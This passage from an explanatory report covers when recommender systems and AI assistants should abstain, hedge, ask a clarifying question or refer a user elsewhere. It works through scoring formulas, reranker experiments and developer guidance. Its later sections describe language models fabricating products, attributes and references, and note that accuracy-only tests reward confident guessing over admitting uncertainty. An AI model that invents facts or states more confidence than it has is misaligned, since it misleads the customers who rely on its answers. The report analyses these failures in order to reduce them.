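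The neighbour filter greatly improved precision with almost no loss of coverage. Without it, the nearest-neighbour recommender had a precision of only 0.037. Requiring two neighbours raised precision to 0.133, three to 0.188 and five to 0.245. With five neighbours, 99.7 per cent of people still received a recommendation. Stricter settings were worse on both measures. With eight neighbours, precision was 0.226 and coverage was 66.9 per cent.

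The filters also raised precision on the other datasets. Requiring six neighbours raised it from 0.023 to 0.243 on MovieLens-1M. Requiring five raised it from 0.260 to 0.308 on Jester, a much smaller gain, though precision there was higher to begin with. The strictest uncertainty ceilings, again with matrix factorisation, brought precision to 0.189 on MovieLens-1M and 0.436 on Jester.

The relevance filter didn't help on the film data. For matrix factorisation, a minimum predicted rating of three stars left precision at 0.093, four stars lowered it to 0.086 and five stars to 0.024. Mesas and Bellogín suggest that the top ten rarely contained items with low predictions. Their measure of precision also made an improvement almost impossible. The list is already in order of predicted rating, so the filter can only cut items off the end, without replacing them. An empty slot counts as a miss,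 so no user's precision can rise, and the average can rise only if users with poor lists drop out of it.

The uncertainty ceiling did not help with the nearest-neighbour recommender either, probably because a prediction based on very few neighbours can appear certain. If there are only two neighbours and both give a film five stars, the standard deviation of their ratings is zero, whereas forty neighbours will almost always disagree a little.

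Both successful filters made the recommendations more conventional. When the system required five neighbours, the share of films recommended to at least one user fell from 62.1 to 32.3 per cent. Under the strictest uncertainty ceiling, it was 9.1 per cent, or about 150 films for the whole population. Novelty, which is low when a system recommends popular items, fell on all three datasets as the filters became stricter. Diversity also fell, except with the neighbour filter on Jester, which has only 150 jokes. Mesas and Bellogín conclude that pursuing confidence can lead a system to recommend the most popular items to everyone. If a designer replaces weak personal recommendations with a popularity list, the personal recommendations that remain may therefore be much the same as that list.

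### How to score an empty slot

Ordinary precision gives a system no reason to hold back, because an empty slot counts as a miss and a guess might be right. The same arithmetic applies to tests of language models that don't penalise wrong answers. Mesas and Bellogín therefore propose a measure called user correctness, adapted from a measure for question-answering systems:

user correctness = (1/N) × (TP + TP × NR/N)

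Each of the *NR* empty slots earns *TP*/*N* of a point, where *TP* is the number of correct items and *N* is the total number of slots. If two of five slots hold correct items, each empty slot is worth 0.4 of a correct item.

They illustrate the measure with six lists for a page with five slots. Items 1 and 5 are right for the user, and items 2, 3 and 4 are wrong. The last column adds another measure, taken from the survey by Hendrickx and colleagues. It counts an item as a success if the system shows it and it is right, or withholds it and it is wrong. For that column, all six lists are assumed to come from the same five candidates.

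| Items shown | Empty slots | Precision | User correctness | Shown and right, or withheld and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| None | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 1, 5 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The first and last lists both contain the two right items, but the last leaves out the three wrong ones. Precision scores the two lists the same, while user correctness gives the first 0.40 and the last 0.64.

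Mesas and Bellogín's measure gives zero to both an empty list and a list of only wrong items, however many, because a gap earns points only when the list also contains a right item. The average over all users also counts anyone who received nothing as a zero. Mesas and Bellogín designed it this way so that a system couldn't score well by recommending nothing. But this means the measure gives no credit for full abstention, which may be the best response to a new customer about whom the system has no data.

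One can work out the threshold that user correctness implies. Take a full list of ten and consider one item with probability *p* of being right, when *t* of the other nine are right. Showing the item gives an expected score of (t + p)/10. Withholding it gives (t + t/10)/10. The system does better by showing it if

p > t/10

With five right items elsewhere on the list, the threshold is 50 per cent. With one it is 10 per cent, and with none the system should show anything that has any chance of being right. The threshold depends on how well the rest of the list performs and not on how serious a mistake would be, so it would be the same for films and bicycle helmets. Under this measure, the least accurate recommenders would also be encouraged to hold back the least.

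The measure in the last column of the table implies a threshold of 50 per cent in every case, which is high for films, because showing an item scores *p* on average and withholding it scores 1 − *p*. In the example, an empty page scores 0.60, more than the full list with its two right items. A recommender with a precision of 0.093 would score over 0.90 if it never recommended anything. Neither measure removes the need to decide how bad mistakes and empty slots are.

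Mesas and Bellogín also define a version of user correctness that accounts for suitable items the system didn't recommend. Suppose two people each get a list with two right items and three empty slots, but only those two items would have suited the first person, while twelve would have suited the second. Both lists have a user correctness of 0.64. The modified version gives the first list 1.0 and the second 0.5, so a short list gets the full score only when there was nothing more to recommend.

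### How much of the gain comes from holding back

User correctness can also be used to check where the improvements came from, because it equals precision when a list has no gaps. At an uncertainty ceiling of 0.92 on MovieLens-100K, every user received a list and both measures were 0.156, so the lists must have been full or nearly full. Precision had already risen by two-thirds, from 0.093, because the filter removed uncertain films from the top ten and films with better evidence took their places.

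The neighbour filter showed the same pattern more strongly. When it required two neighbours, everyone still received a list, and precision and user correctness were both 0.133, over three and a half times the original precision. Even with five neighbours required, the two figures differed only slightly, at 0.245 and 0.259. Almost all of the gain therefore came from replacing items. The original recommender put films with one enthusiastic neighbour at the top, and a designer could have corrected that by ranking those films lower.

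Mesas and Bellogín tried something close to this. They kept every item and ranked by the predicted rating plus λ standard deviations. A negative λ, the cautious choice, improved matrix factorisation on all three datasets. Across both types of recommender, some value of λ always helped, sometimes doubling precision with no change in coverage. The nearest-neighbour recommender did better with a positive λ, which favours uncertain items. Mesas and Bellogín think this is because films with many neighbours' ratings tend to have larger standard deviations, which fits the explanation above for why the uncertainty ceiling failed.

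At the strictest uncertainty ceilings, the system mostly withheld entire lists rather than individual recommendations. The 28.2 per cent of people who still received recommendations at 0.82 mostly seem to have had nearly full lists, and everyone else had none. Those who remained may also have been easier to serve. A system's predictions are usually most certain for people who have rated a lot of films, and these people also have more ratings in the test set for a recommendation to match. Some of the rise in precision to 0.326 could therefore come from the change in who was counted. Working out how much would require the unfiltered precision for the same people, which the published results don't include.

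The definition of a right item raises a further doubt. Any film the user had rated counted as right, even if she gave it one star, and any film she hadn't rated counted as wrong, even if she would have loved it. Mesas and Bellogín acknowledge that this is counter-intuitive, but say that setting a minimum rating in preliminary tests barely changed the order of the algorithms. That addresses the problem with low ratings but not the one with unrated films, because people are more likely to have rated popular films. Requiring five neighbours to have rated a film makes it more likely that the user has rated it too, even if the filter has identified nothing about her taste. A list of the most-rated films might also have scored well on this test, but their results tables don't include one for comparison.

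The experiments also used only stored ratings, without asking any users, so they didn't test whether one bad recommendation does more harm than an empty slot, which depends on how people react. Mesas and Bellogín acknowledge this and propose live tests of how people value wrong recommendations compared with missing ones. They add that someone who expects ten recommendations and gets fewer may lose confidence in the system.

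These results are a good reason for a recommender to consider how much evidence it has, but a much weaker reason for it to leave slots empty, because most of the benefit was available without doing so.

### Withholding a whole set of search results

Search engines offer a cleaner test because they can withhold the entire answer to a request. A typical engine quickly retrieves a set of candidate documents, then orders them with a slower model called a reranker. In *Towards Trustworthy Reranking*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Faysse and colleagues (2024) added a rule that shows the ranking only if a measure of confidence exceeds a threshold. No documents move up to replace others, so any improvement comes from choosing which requests to answer.

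Their method uses only the ten relevance scores that the reranker gives the candidates. They compared three simple measures of confidence: the highest score, the spread of the scores, and the gap between the top two. The fourth measure was a formula, fitted to requests with known answers, that predicts the quality of the ranking from all ten scores in order. They tested 22 models on six datasets in three languages, and measured how much the average quality of the remaining rankings rose as they withheld more rankings. On their scale, 0 means no better than withholding at random and 100 per cent means always withholding the worst rankings first.

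The fitted formula averaged 37.4 per cent, compared with 28.5 for the spread of scores, 27.5 for the highest score and 21.5 for the gap between the top two. All four were clearly better than chance but far from perfect. The formula needed about 40 labelled requests on average to outperform the spread of scores, which is modest work for most companies. But when Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fitted it on one dataset and used it on the others, it averaged 27.8 per cent for one of the models, compared with 30.4 for the spread of scores. A shop that fitted the formula to requests for boots would have to check it again before using it for medicines.

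Withholding also helped most when the model already ranked well, with a correlation of 0.73 between a model's ordinary performance and its benefit from withholding. A weak reranker makes more mistakes, but its scores are also less useful for detecting them. Abstention can therefore improve a fairly good system, but Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues warn against expecting it to fix a poor one.

### Tasks that suit withholding

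Mesas and Bellogín propose their filters only for certain uses. They consider them suitable when someone wants a few good items, or when a system marks items on a page the person is already reading, since it can leave the doubtful ones unmarked. They also see no problem, in principle, with using the filters to recommend a sequence, such as a series of songs.

They advise against the filters for people who are just browsing, because accuracy matters less to them than other qualities. They also advise against the filters when someone needs to find every good item. A lawyer looking for all the relevant cases would rather read ten useless ones than miss the one that decides the matter, so an omission may be worse for her than a mistake. They leave the question open for people who want to find out whether a recommender can be trusted, since a recommendation the system rates as confident may not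 seem trustworthy to the reader.

The customer who needs wide boots belongs to the first group, because she wants one good pair. But if she saw an empty page, she couldn't tell whether the shop has no boots in her width or doesn't record widths. In the first case she should try another shop, and in the second she could phone and ask someone to measure a pair. The assistant can also abstain by referring her to someone else, an option that *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) includes for doubtful cases. If the assistant told her that the catalogue has no widths and gave her the shop's number, the loss from abstaining might fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The threshold for recommending boots that she can't return would then rise from 0.70 to 0.78.

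## The case for a graded answer that states its doubt

An assistant that recommends no boots can still help the customer by telling her that the catalogue doesn't list widths and giving her the shop's phone number. Supporters of graded answers think the assistant shouldn't have to choose between recommending and staying silent, because a plain recommendation wouldn't tell her that the widths are missing and an empty page wouldn't show her the boots that might fit.

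Suppose the shop doesn't accept returns and its best pair has an even chance of fitting. As before, boots that fit are worth 1 to her, boots that pinch −4, and no recommendation −0.5. A plain recommendation is worth 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so it seems right to withhold it. But if the assistant names the same pair and adds that the shop has no record of its width, she can phone and have someone measure it before she orders. If the call costs her 0.1 and settles the matter, she gets boots that fit half the time and looks elsewhere the other half:

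0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.15

The odds are the same, but the warning turns a bad recommendation into a good one only if she makes the call. For a customer who ignores the warning, the value is still −1.5. With these values, the tentative answer is better than no recommendation only if more than about 61 per cent of customers check before they buy.

### Seven possible answers

| Answer | When it fits | Example |
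|---|---|---|
| Plain recommendation | Confidence is above the threshold | Staff have measured a pair, and it is wide enough |
| Tentative recommendation that names the missing fact | The customer can check the fact or undo a mistake cheaply | A well-reviewed pair of unknown width that she can return |
| Shortlist without a winner | Several items are about equally good, or the choice depends on taste | Two wide pairs with a 90 and an 89 per cent chance of pleasing her |
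| Clarifying question | The customer has the missing fact | She hasn't mentioned whether she walks on roads or mountains |
| "Nothing here meets your request" | Good evidence rules out every item | Staff have measured every pair, and all are narrow |
| Referral to a person | Somebody else can find the missing fact, or the decision needs an expert | A shop assistant can measure her feet |
| No recommendation | Nobody can supply the fact in time, and a mistake would be expensive | She leaves for a long trek tonight, and the shop has closed |

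The choice depends largely on who has the missing fact. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) cites a distinction between uncertainty about what the user wants and uncertainty in the model's predictions. Asking the user can remove only the first. The customer has already said that her foot is wide. Asking for its width in millimetres wouldn't help, because the catalogue has no figure to compare it with, and it would wrongly suggest that the assistant could use the answer.

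The right response to a cold start therefore depends on which data is missing. If the customer is new, the system can ask what she needs. She knows less about a new boot than the shop does, so in that case a tentative recommendation or a referral makes more sense. A question is usually best when someone's tastes may have changed, because a customer who bought trail-running shoes for years can quickly explain that she has had an operation on her foot.

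When buyers of a hiking boot are split between five stars and one, the assistant could look for the reason in their comments. The sole might be stiff, which suits people who carry heavy packs but annoys others. The assistant could then ask the shopper about her pack, or put the boot on a shortlist and explain the disagreement. If the comments reveal no pattern, the doubt may be aleatoric, meaning that more information would not reduce it, and the assistant can only report that opinions are split.

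"Nothing here meets your request" is a strong claim and needs evidence against every item. A search that returns no wide boots isn't that evidence if the shop never recorded widths. An assistant that says this anyway may send the customer away from a shop with a dozen suitable pairs.

An assistant can also name a tentative choice and ask a question in the same message, which gives an impatient customer something to look at straight away.

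### The value of a question

Suppose the shop has only two pairs left in the customer's size, and neither can be returned. Buyers' comments suggest one has extra room at the toes and the other across the instep. The customer has said only that her foot is wide, so each pair has a 0.5 chance of fitting. Recommending either pair is worth −1.5, and abstaining is worth −0.5.

The assistant could ask where boots usually pinch her. If answering costs her 0.1 and raises the chance of choosing the right pair to 0.9, asking is worth

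0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 − 0.1 = 0.4

which is 0.9 better than abstaining. Before subtracting the cost of answering, the question adds 1.0, so it would be worth asking at any cost below that.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general rule. Let *b*(θ) be the probability that the user's needs are θ, and let U(θ, a) be the value of action *a* to someone with those needs. The value of acting now is that of the best available action:

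V(b) = max over *a* of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

For each possible answer *y* to a question *q*, the system works out the updated probabilities *b*ᵧ and the best action it could then take. The value of the question is the average improvement:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(*b*ᵧ) − V(b)

The system asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden it puts on the user, and acts if no question is worth that burden. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

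A question can reduce uncertainty without being worth asking. If the answer about pinching raised the chance of a fit to only 0.65, recommending would be worth 0.65 − 1.4 = −0.75, and the assistant should still abstain. The customer would have lost 0.1 by answering a question that didn't change the decision. With these values, the question must raise the chance above 0.72 to be worth asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the same principle in an assistant called REVOIR, which compares the expected benefit of asking with that of acting. REVOIR achieved more task success with fewer questions than several alternatives, including one that picks questions by how much information they are likely to yield.

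Answers can also be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026), which studies how a personalised assistant can distinguish a real change in someone's preferences from planted false memories, works out a simple case in which every wrong decision costs 1. Asking is better than deciding when

e > κ + ε

where *e* is the chance of deciding wrongly without asking, κ is the cost of the question and ε is the chance that the answer is wrong. Suppose a shop's system has a 0.3 chance of misjudging whether the runner's needs have changed, a question costs 0.1, and she would answer wrongly one time in twenty. It should ask, because 0.3 is greater than 0.15. If the system had only a 0.1 chance of misjudging her, it should decide without asking. The formula assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions, so it wouldn't cover a customer who politely agrees with whatever the assistant suggests. It is a mathematical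 result and provides no evidence about how accurately people answer such questions.

### Tests of clarifying questions

Dong and colleagues implemented their rule with two language models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model first estimates how likely each possible need is. It then takes a set of multiple-choice or yes/no questions, predicts the answers, and re-estimates the probabilities after each imagined answer. The software can then compute each question's value before the user sees any of them.

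In one test, Dong and colleagues took detailed requests from a shopping benchmark, such as one for a red Adidas T-shirt in medium, and removed some of the details. The model then had to decide whether to search for any T-shirt or ask first. In another test, the model saw five of a traveller's past flight choices and predicted which of three new flights she would prefer. In the third, it guessed an animal from a set of 100, for a reward of 1, or a patient's illness from a set of 15, for a reward of 10.

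The researchers compared the rule with simpler methods, such as asking a fixed number of questions or continuing until the model reported a certain level of confidence. The rule matched or outperformed the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the simpler methods for each task but not the rule. The table gives Gemini's results on the guessing games at different costs per question.

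| Cost per question | Best simpler method | Its reward | Reward with the value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

When the penalty for each question was highest, the rule did worse than asking no questions. With accurate probabilities this shouldn't happen on average, because the rule allows a question only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. The model probably overestimated how much the answers would help. A shop that used the rule with customers who dislike questions could have the same problem, and a simple limit of one question might work better.

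The guessing games also gave the model no way to abstain, and a wrong guess earned nothing but carried no further penalty. They therefore compared asking with guessing, and didn't cover cases where a wrong recommendation leaves the user worse off, such as with boots that pinch and can't be returned. Dong and colleagues supplied the candidate questions, so the tests measured how well the model decided when to ask, but not how well it could write a question.

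*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Google trained a small model, Gemma 7B, to ask about a film viewer's preferences. They started with profiles of viewers that a language model had written from their ratings. A larger model sorted the facts in each profile from general to specific and wrote a question for each one. The researchers then removed the facts one at a time, most specific first, until the profile was empty. They reversed these steps to make training examples, from which Gemma learned to read a partial profile and ask for the next missing fact.

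To test it, they had the trained model ask up to ten questions of a second model that played the viewer, then compared the resulting profile with the original. Training raised the overlap in wording from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE, where 1 is a perfect match. The model tended to ask about genre and decade first, then directors and tone, and finally details such as special effects.

That order suits someone with no clear idea of what to watch. It suits the customer with a wide foot less well, because she mentioned her most important requirement first and would gain little from a general question about what kind of walking she enjoys. The study also measured how completely the model rebuilt a profile, but not whether it could then recommend better films. The simulated viewer always replied, whereas a real one might have stopped answering after the third question.

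### Building the answers into the system

An assistant can give a graded answer only if its software has a place to record it. Many shops' systems pass a recommendation from one program to another as a record with fixed fields. If the item field is compulsory, the assistant has to name an item even when the honest answer would be to leave the field empty. Experiments are needed to find out whether this leads models to invent products.

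A better record could have these fields:

| Field | Permitted contents | Contents for the wide-boot request |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Any of the seven answers, with "insufficient evidence" for no recommendation | Tentative |
| Item | One or more catalogue entries, or nothing | The Fellside boot (an invented name) |
| Evidence found | Facts relevant to the request, with their sources | In stock in her size; 4.7 stars from 900 buyers |
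| Evidence missing | Facts the request depends on that no source supplies | Width |
| Next step | A question, a referral or nothing | Phone the shop, where staff can measure a pair |

Separating the evidence found from the evidence missing prevents nine hundred good reviews from concealing the lack of a width.

A scoring recommender needs a measure of confidence to set the status. Knyazev and Oosterhuis show that a model about as simple as matrix factorisation can learn one. A shop would still need to check the customer's requirements against the fields in its catalogue.

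Ordinary software can then enforce some rules without judging the boots:

- If the status is "insufficient evidence", the item field must be empty.
- A tentative recommendation must list at least one missing fact.
- A plain recommendation can't have a missing fact that the customer asked about.
- "Nothing here meets your request" requires a recorded reason for rejecting every candidate.

These rules catch contradictions, but they don't catch a false width that a model enters under "evidence found". To catch that, the software has to compare the entry with its cited source.

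Without these fields, an assistant might write:

> The Fellside is the perfect choice for wide feet, with a roomy fit that stays comfortable all day.

With them, it could write:

> We don't have width measurements for our boots, so I can't tell whether the Fellside will fit a wide foot. It's in stock in your size, and 900 buyers give it an average of 4.7 stars. You can return it if you pay the postage, or phone the shop and ask someone to measure a pair first.

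The second answer is longer, but every sentence is based on something in the record or in the shop's policy. It also gives the customer two ways to deal with the doubt. If the shop didn't accept returns, the phone call should come first.

A later program can still undo this work. A ranking stage may move the Fellside to the top and attach a "Best match" badge. A language model that shortens the text may remove the opening sentence, or a phone screen may cut the message off before the warning. If ranking, text generation and display each preserve the warning 95 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, about 86 per cent of customers see it. Roughly one in seven gets a firm claim that the evidence doesn't support.

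The designer can prevent this by letting later stages weaken a status but never strengthen it without new evidence. If staff measure the Fellside, its record can change from "tentative" to "plain recommendation". A high position in the ranking isn't new evidence. The display program should copy the note about what is missing from the record and show it next to the item's name, so that the warning doesn't depend on a language model repeating it.

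### What AI developers prescribe

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Express uncertainty" and "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours in the first version. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, much like the calculation above but without numbers. The model should first try to find the missing information in the conversation or a trusted source, and ask the user only if doubt remains.

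OpenAI usually prefers that the model make a reasonable attempt at an answer and mention what information would improve it, unless a wrong assumption would cause too much trouble or the request is too unclear. If a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, for example, the model should list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to help if the user meant another Rochester. But if a user asks for a Valentine's card to a husband, OpenAI prefers that the model ask a question first, because a generic card would be of little use.

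The two examples fit the value-of-information rule. Most people who ask about Rochester probably mean the larger city, and someone who meant the one in Minnesota will notice the mistake at once. But a customer who is shown boots of unknown width can't tell from the page if they are the wrong width. OpenAI's general advice to attempt an answer therefore suits the wide-boot request only if the model adds that the width is unknown. In the same document, OpenAI tells models not to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, and the lack of width data clearly would.

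In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), its guidance for its assistant, Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. So calling a well-supported recommendation "just a suggestion" is a fault too. Anthropic also objects to deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy, to unnecessary caveats, and to asking more clarifying questions than a simple task needs.

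Neither company gives a threshold or a list of output states, so both leave most of the design to the model's judgement and to the shop using it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to its guidance added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle unsupported premises. A customer who asks for "your widest boot" relies on such a premise, since she assumes the shop has measured how wide its boots are.

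Published guidance isn't proof of how a model behaves. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as partly a target for future behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers, using language models to judge the responses. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's principles 84 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 79 per cent of the time. These averages cover many kinds of behaviour, so a model could score well and still handle missing product data badly. Both models are now old, and the audit came before Anthropic's 2026 text. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own tests for the Model Spec, introduced in March 2026. A company that sells boots would learn more from testing a model on a few hundred of its own requests with known gaps in the data.

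### Boilerplate, tired users and extra mistakes

Critics of graded answers worry that hedges will turn into boilerplate. A company that wants to avoid complaints has a reason to mark everything as tentative, and customers who see the same warning on every product will stop reading it. Suppose 60 per cent of an assistant's recommendations succeed. If it labels half of them plain and half tentative, with success rates of 80 and 40 per cent, the label is very informative. If it labels 95 per cent of them tentative and the plain ones still succeed 80 per cent of the time, the tentative ones succeed about 59 per cent of the time, so a customer who sees the tentative label learns almost nothing beyond the overall success rate.

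The best protection against generic caveats is to require each one to name a specific missing fact. "We have no width for this boot" can appear only under a boot that staff haven't measured, whereas "results may vary" could appear under any product. Designers can also track how often each status occurs, and investigate if nearly everything becomes tentative. But if the catalogue has no widths, every customer with a wide foot will see the same accurate warning under every boot. The shop can remove the warning by measuring its stock, and until then it could show it once at the top of the list.

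Questions also tire people, and a system that asks a fixed number of them can do more harm than good. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the total reward from a fixed number of questions first rose and then fell as the number increased. Their own rule applies the same penalty to every question, which they accept is a simplification. A customer may not mind the first question but resent the fourth. In the example with two non-returnable pairs, a second question that raised the chance of a fit from 0.9 to 0.95 would add 0.25. That is worth asking if the penalty is 0.1, but not if the customer is tired of questions and the penalty has risen to 0.3.

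The timing of a question also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites research showing that the outcome of a task depends on when an interruption occurs. A customer will find a question about width much less annoying before comparing eight boots than at the checkout. Where possible, the assistant should search first and show provisional results while it waits for a reply. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* points out that when someone supervises several AI agents at once, a question about one task uses attention that another may need.

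Some questions also ask for private information. A pharmacy's assistant may need to know what other medicines a customer takes, but a bookshop's assistant has no good reason to ask about her health. Dong and colleagues recommend collecting as little as possible and letting users decline to answer. A customer who declines should still get the best answer available without that information, with its status adjusted to reflect what is missing.

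The hardest objection to answer is that more outputs create more ways to err. A system that can only recommend or abstain can confuse the two in two ways. With seven outputs, there are 42 possible confusions. Extra options can do harm in practice because the system has to choose among them using imperfect estimates, even though in theory it could always ignore them. The last two rows of Dong and colleagues' results show that a more sophisticated method can do worse than a simple one.

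But many of these errors would do little harm. If the assistant gives a shortlist where a tentative recommendation would have been better, the customer still sees suitable boots and learns which fact is missing. The serious errors are a plain recommendation without evidence and a claim that nothing fits when the shop doesn't know. Designers can concentrate their tests on these. They could take a catalogue with known widths, remove the width field, and check that the assistant stops making plain recommendations for wide feet. Then they could restore the field, remove every wide boot from stock, and check that the assistant reports that nothing fits.

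A shop doesn't have to start with all seven states either. A small one could begin with plain recommendations, tentative recommendations and referrals, and add questions once it knows which answers it can match to its catalogue. If its system can't reliably distinguish a boot of unknown width from a narrow one, the shop should leave out "nothing here meets your request".

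## Whether a forced answer leads to fabrication

Suppose a customer asks for a boot that fits a wide foot, and the shop's software rejects any record that doesn't name an item. The assistant has no information about the boots' widths, but it still has to name an item.

A scoring recommender names the highest-scoring boot in its catalogue, so at worst the customer gets a real boot that pinches. A language model can make the same mistake, but because it writes its answer as text, it can also fabricate, presenting an invented item, attribute or reason as fact. It might name a boot that nobody makes, falsely describe a real boot as "extra wide", or invent a claim that hikers with wide feet recommend it.

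*RecRM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recommendation assistants, sorts these inventions into two types of "hallucination", the usual research term for a plausible, confident falsehood from a language model. Item hallucinations are made-up products and merchants, and attributes that conflict with the real record. Content hallucinations are claims without a factual basis, such as misleading advice. The customer will probably care more about how soon she can notice the problem than about its type. She will learn that a boot doesn't exist when she tries to order it, but she may believe an invented width until the boots arrive.

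### Facts that a model has seen once or never

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an influential explanation of why models invent things. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, and the article appeared in *Nature*. It opens with ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each explaining what "PGGB" stands for. One answer was a statistical method, another an investment fund and the third a group-buying scheme. All three were wrong, and none of the models answered "I don't know".

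During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that the resulting base model will write falsehoods even if every sentence in that text is true.

Their proof compares writing statements with the easier task of judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random, plausible errors. A base model can take this test if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. It can then fail in two ways:

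- It accepts an error. The model must have given that error a fairly high probability, so it will sometimes write it.
- It rejects a true statement, which puts that statement in the low-probability group. Pretraining pushes the model to give this group as a whole about the same total probability as it has in the real text. The true statements in the group are few and each has a tiny probability, so most of the total goes to errors.

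Both kinds of failure therefore lead to errors in what the model writes:

err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

err is the share of the model's output that contains an error, errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of test statements it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures how far the total probability of the model's more likely statements differs from their share of the real text, and pretraining tends to make it small. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is small too. A model that misjudges 10 per cent of such statements will make errors in at least about 20 per cent of its output.

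A model can learn spelling and grammar from examples because they follow patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate on facts without a pattern is at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

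The connection comes from an estimate by Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, there is about a one-in-five chance that her next sighting will be of a species new to her. In the same way, the number of facts that appear only once in a model's training data indicates how many are missing from it.

The exact result subtracts several corrections:

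err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of facts seen once, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. For birthdays with sr = 0.20 and a hundred million examples, the corrections other than δ come to about 0.02, so the guaranteed error rate is 18 per cent. With only a million examples, it falls to about 8 per cent.

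A boot's width could easily be a fact of this kind, because it may appear on a single product page or nowhere at all, while hundreds of reviews may describe a famous trainer. The theory therefore predicts that a model writing from memory will invent more about niche products. But the theory applies to base models, before developers train them further. Repetition also doesn't always prevent invention. Kalai and colleagues note that models are notorious for inventing references, even though the titles of books and articles usually appear in many places. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The same may be true of product names.

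Researchers disagree about whether models can avoid fabrication. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that they can, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, call hallucination mathematically inevitable. For any list of models that a computer program could generate, they define the right answers so that each model gets at least one question wrong.

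The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Mohsin and colleagues count every output other than the right answer as a hallucination, so "I don't know" would count as one. Another of their proofs concerns whether a computer program will ever finish running, which no method can answer correctly in every case. That proof is about forced outputs, because its models must answer yes or no. With a third option, a model could avoid saying anything false, though it would leave some questions unanswered.

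### How tests reward guessing

Further training corrects many of a base model's errors. Kalai and colleagues think some remain partly because of how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, while abstaining always scores zero. Even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right is therefore worth making, as in an exam without negative marking. Recommender tests that measure precision reward guessing in the same way.

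Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests, and only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. But under its marking instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 out of 10 for being unhelpful, while an otherwise fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

They propose deducting points for errors. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −L and an abstention 0, Chow's rule is to answer only when

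p > L / (1 + L)

To make a model answer only when its confidence is above *t*, the test should therefore set

L = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the model should give it. One with a 70 per cent chance has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 for a threshold of 0.9.

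Tests that penalize wrong answers are an old idea, but a model can't adapt to an undisclosed penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend "open-rubric" tests, which state the scoring in the question. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high.

In February 2026, they tried this on four leading models of the time with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell in the table gives the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

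| Model | Scoring not stated, no penalty | Scoring not stated, penalty of 1 | Scoring stated, no penalty | Scoring stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
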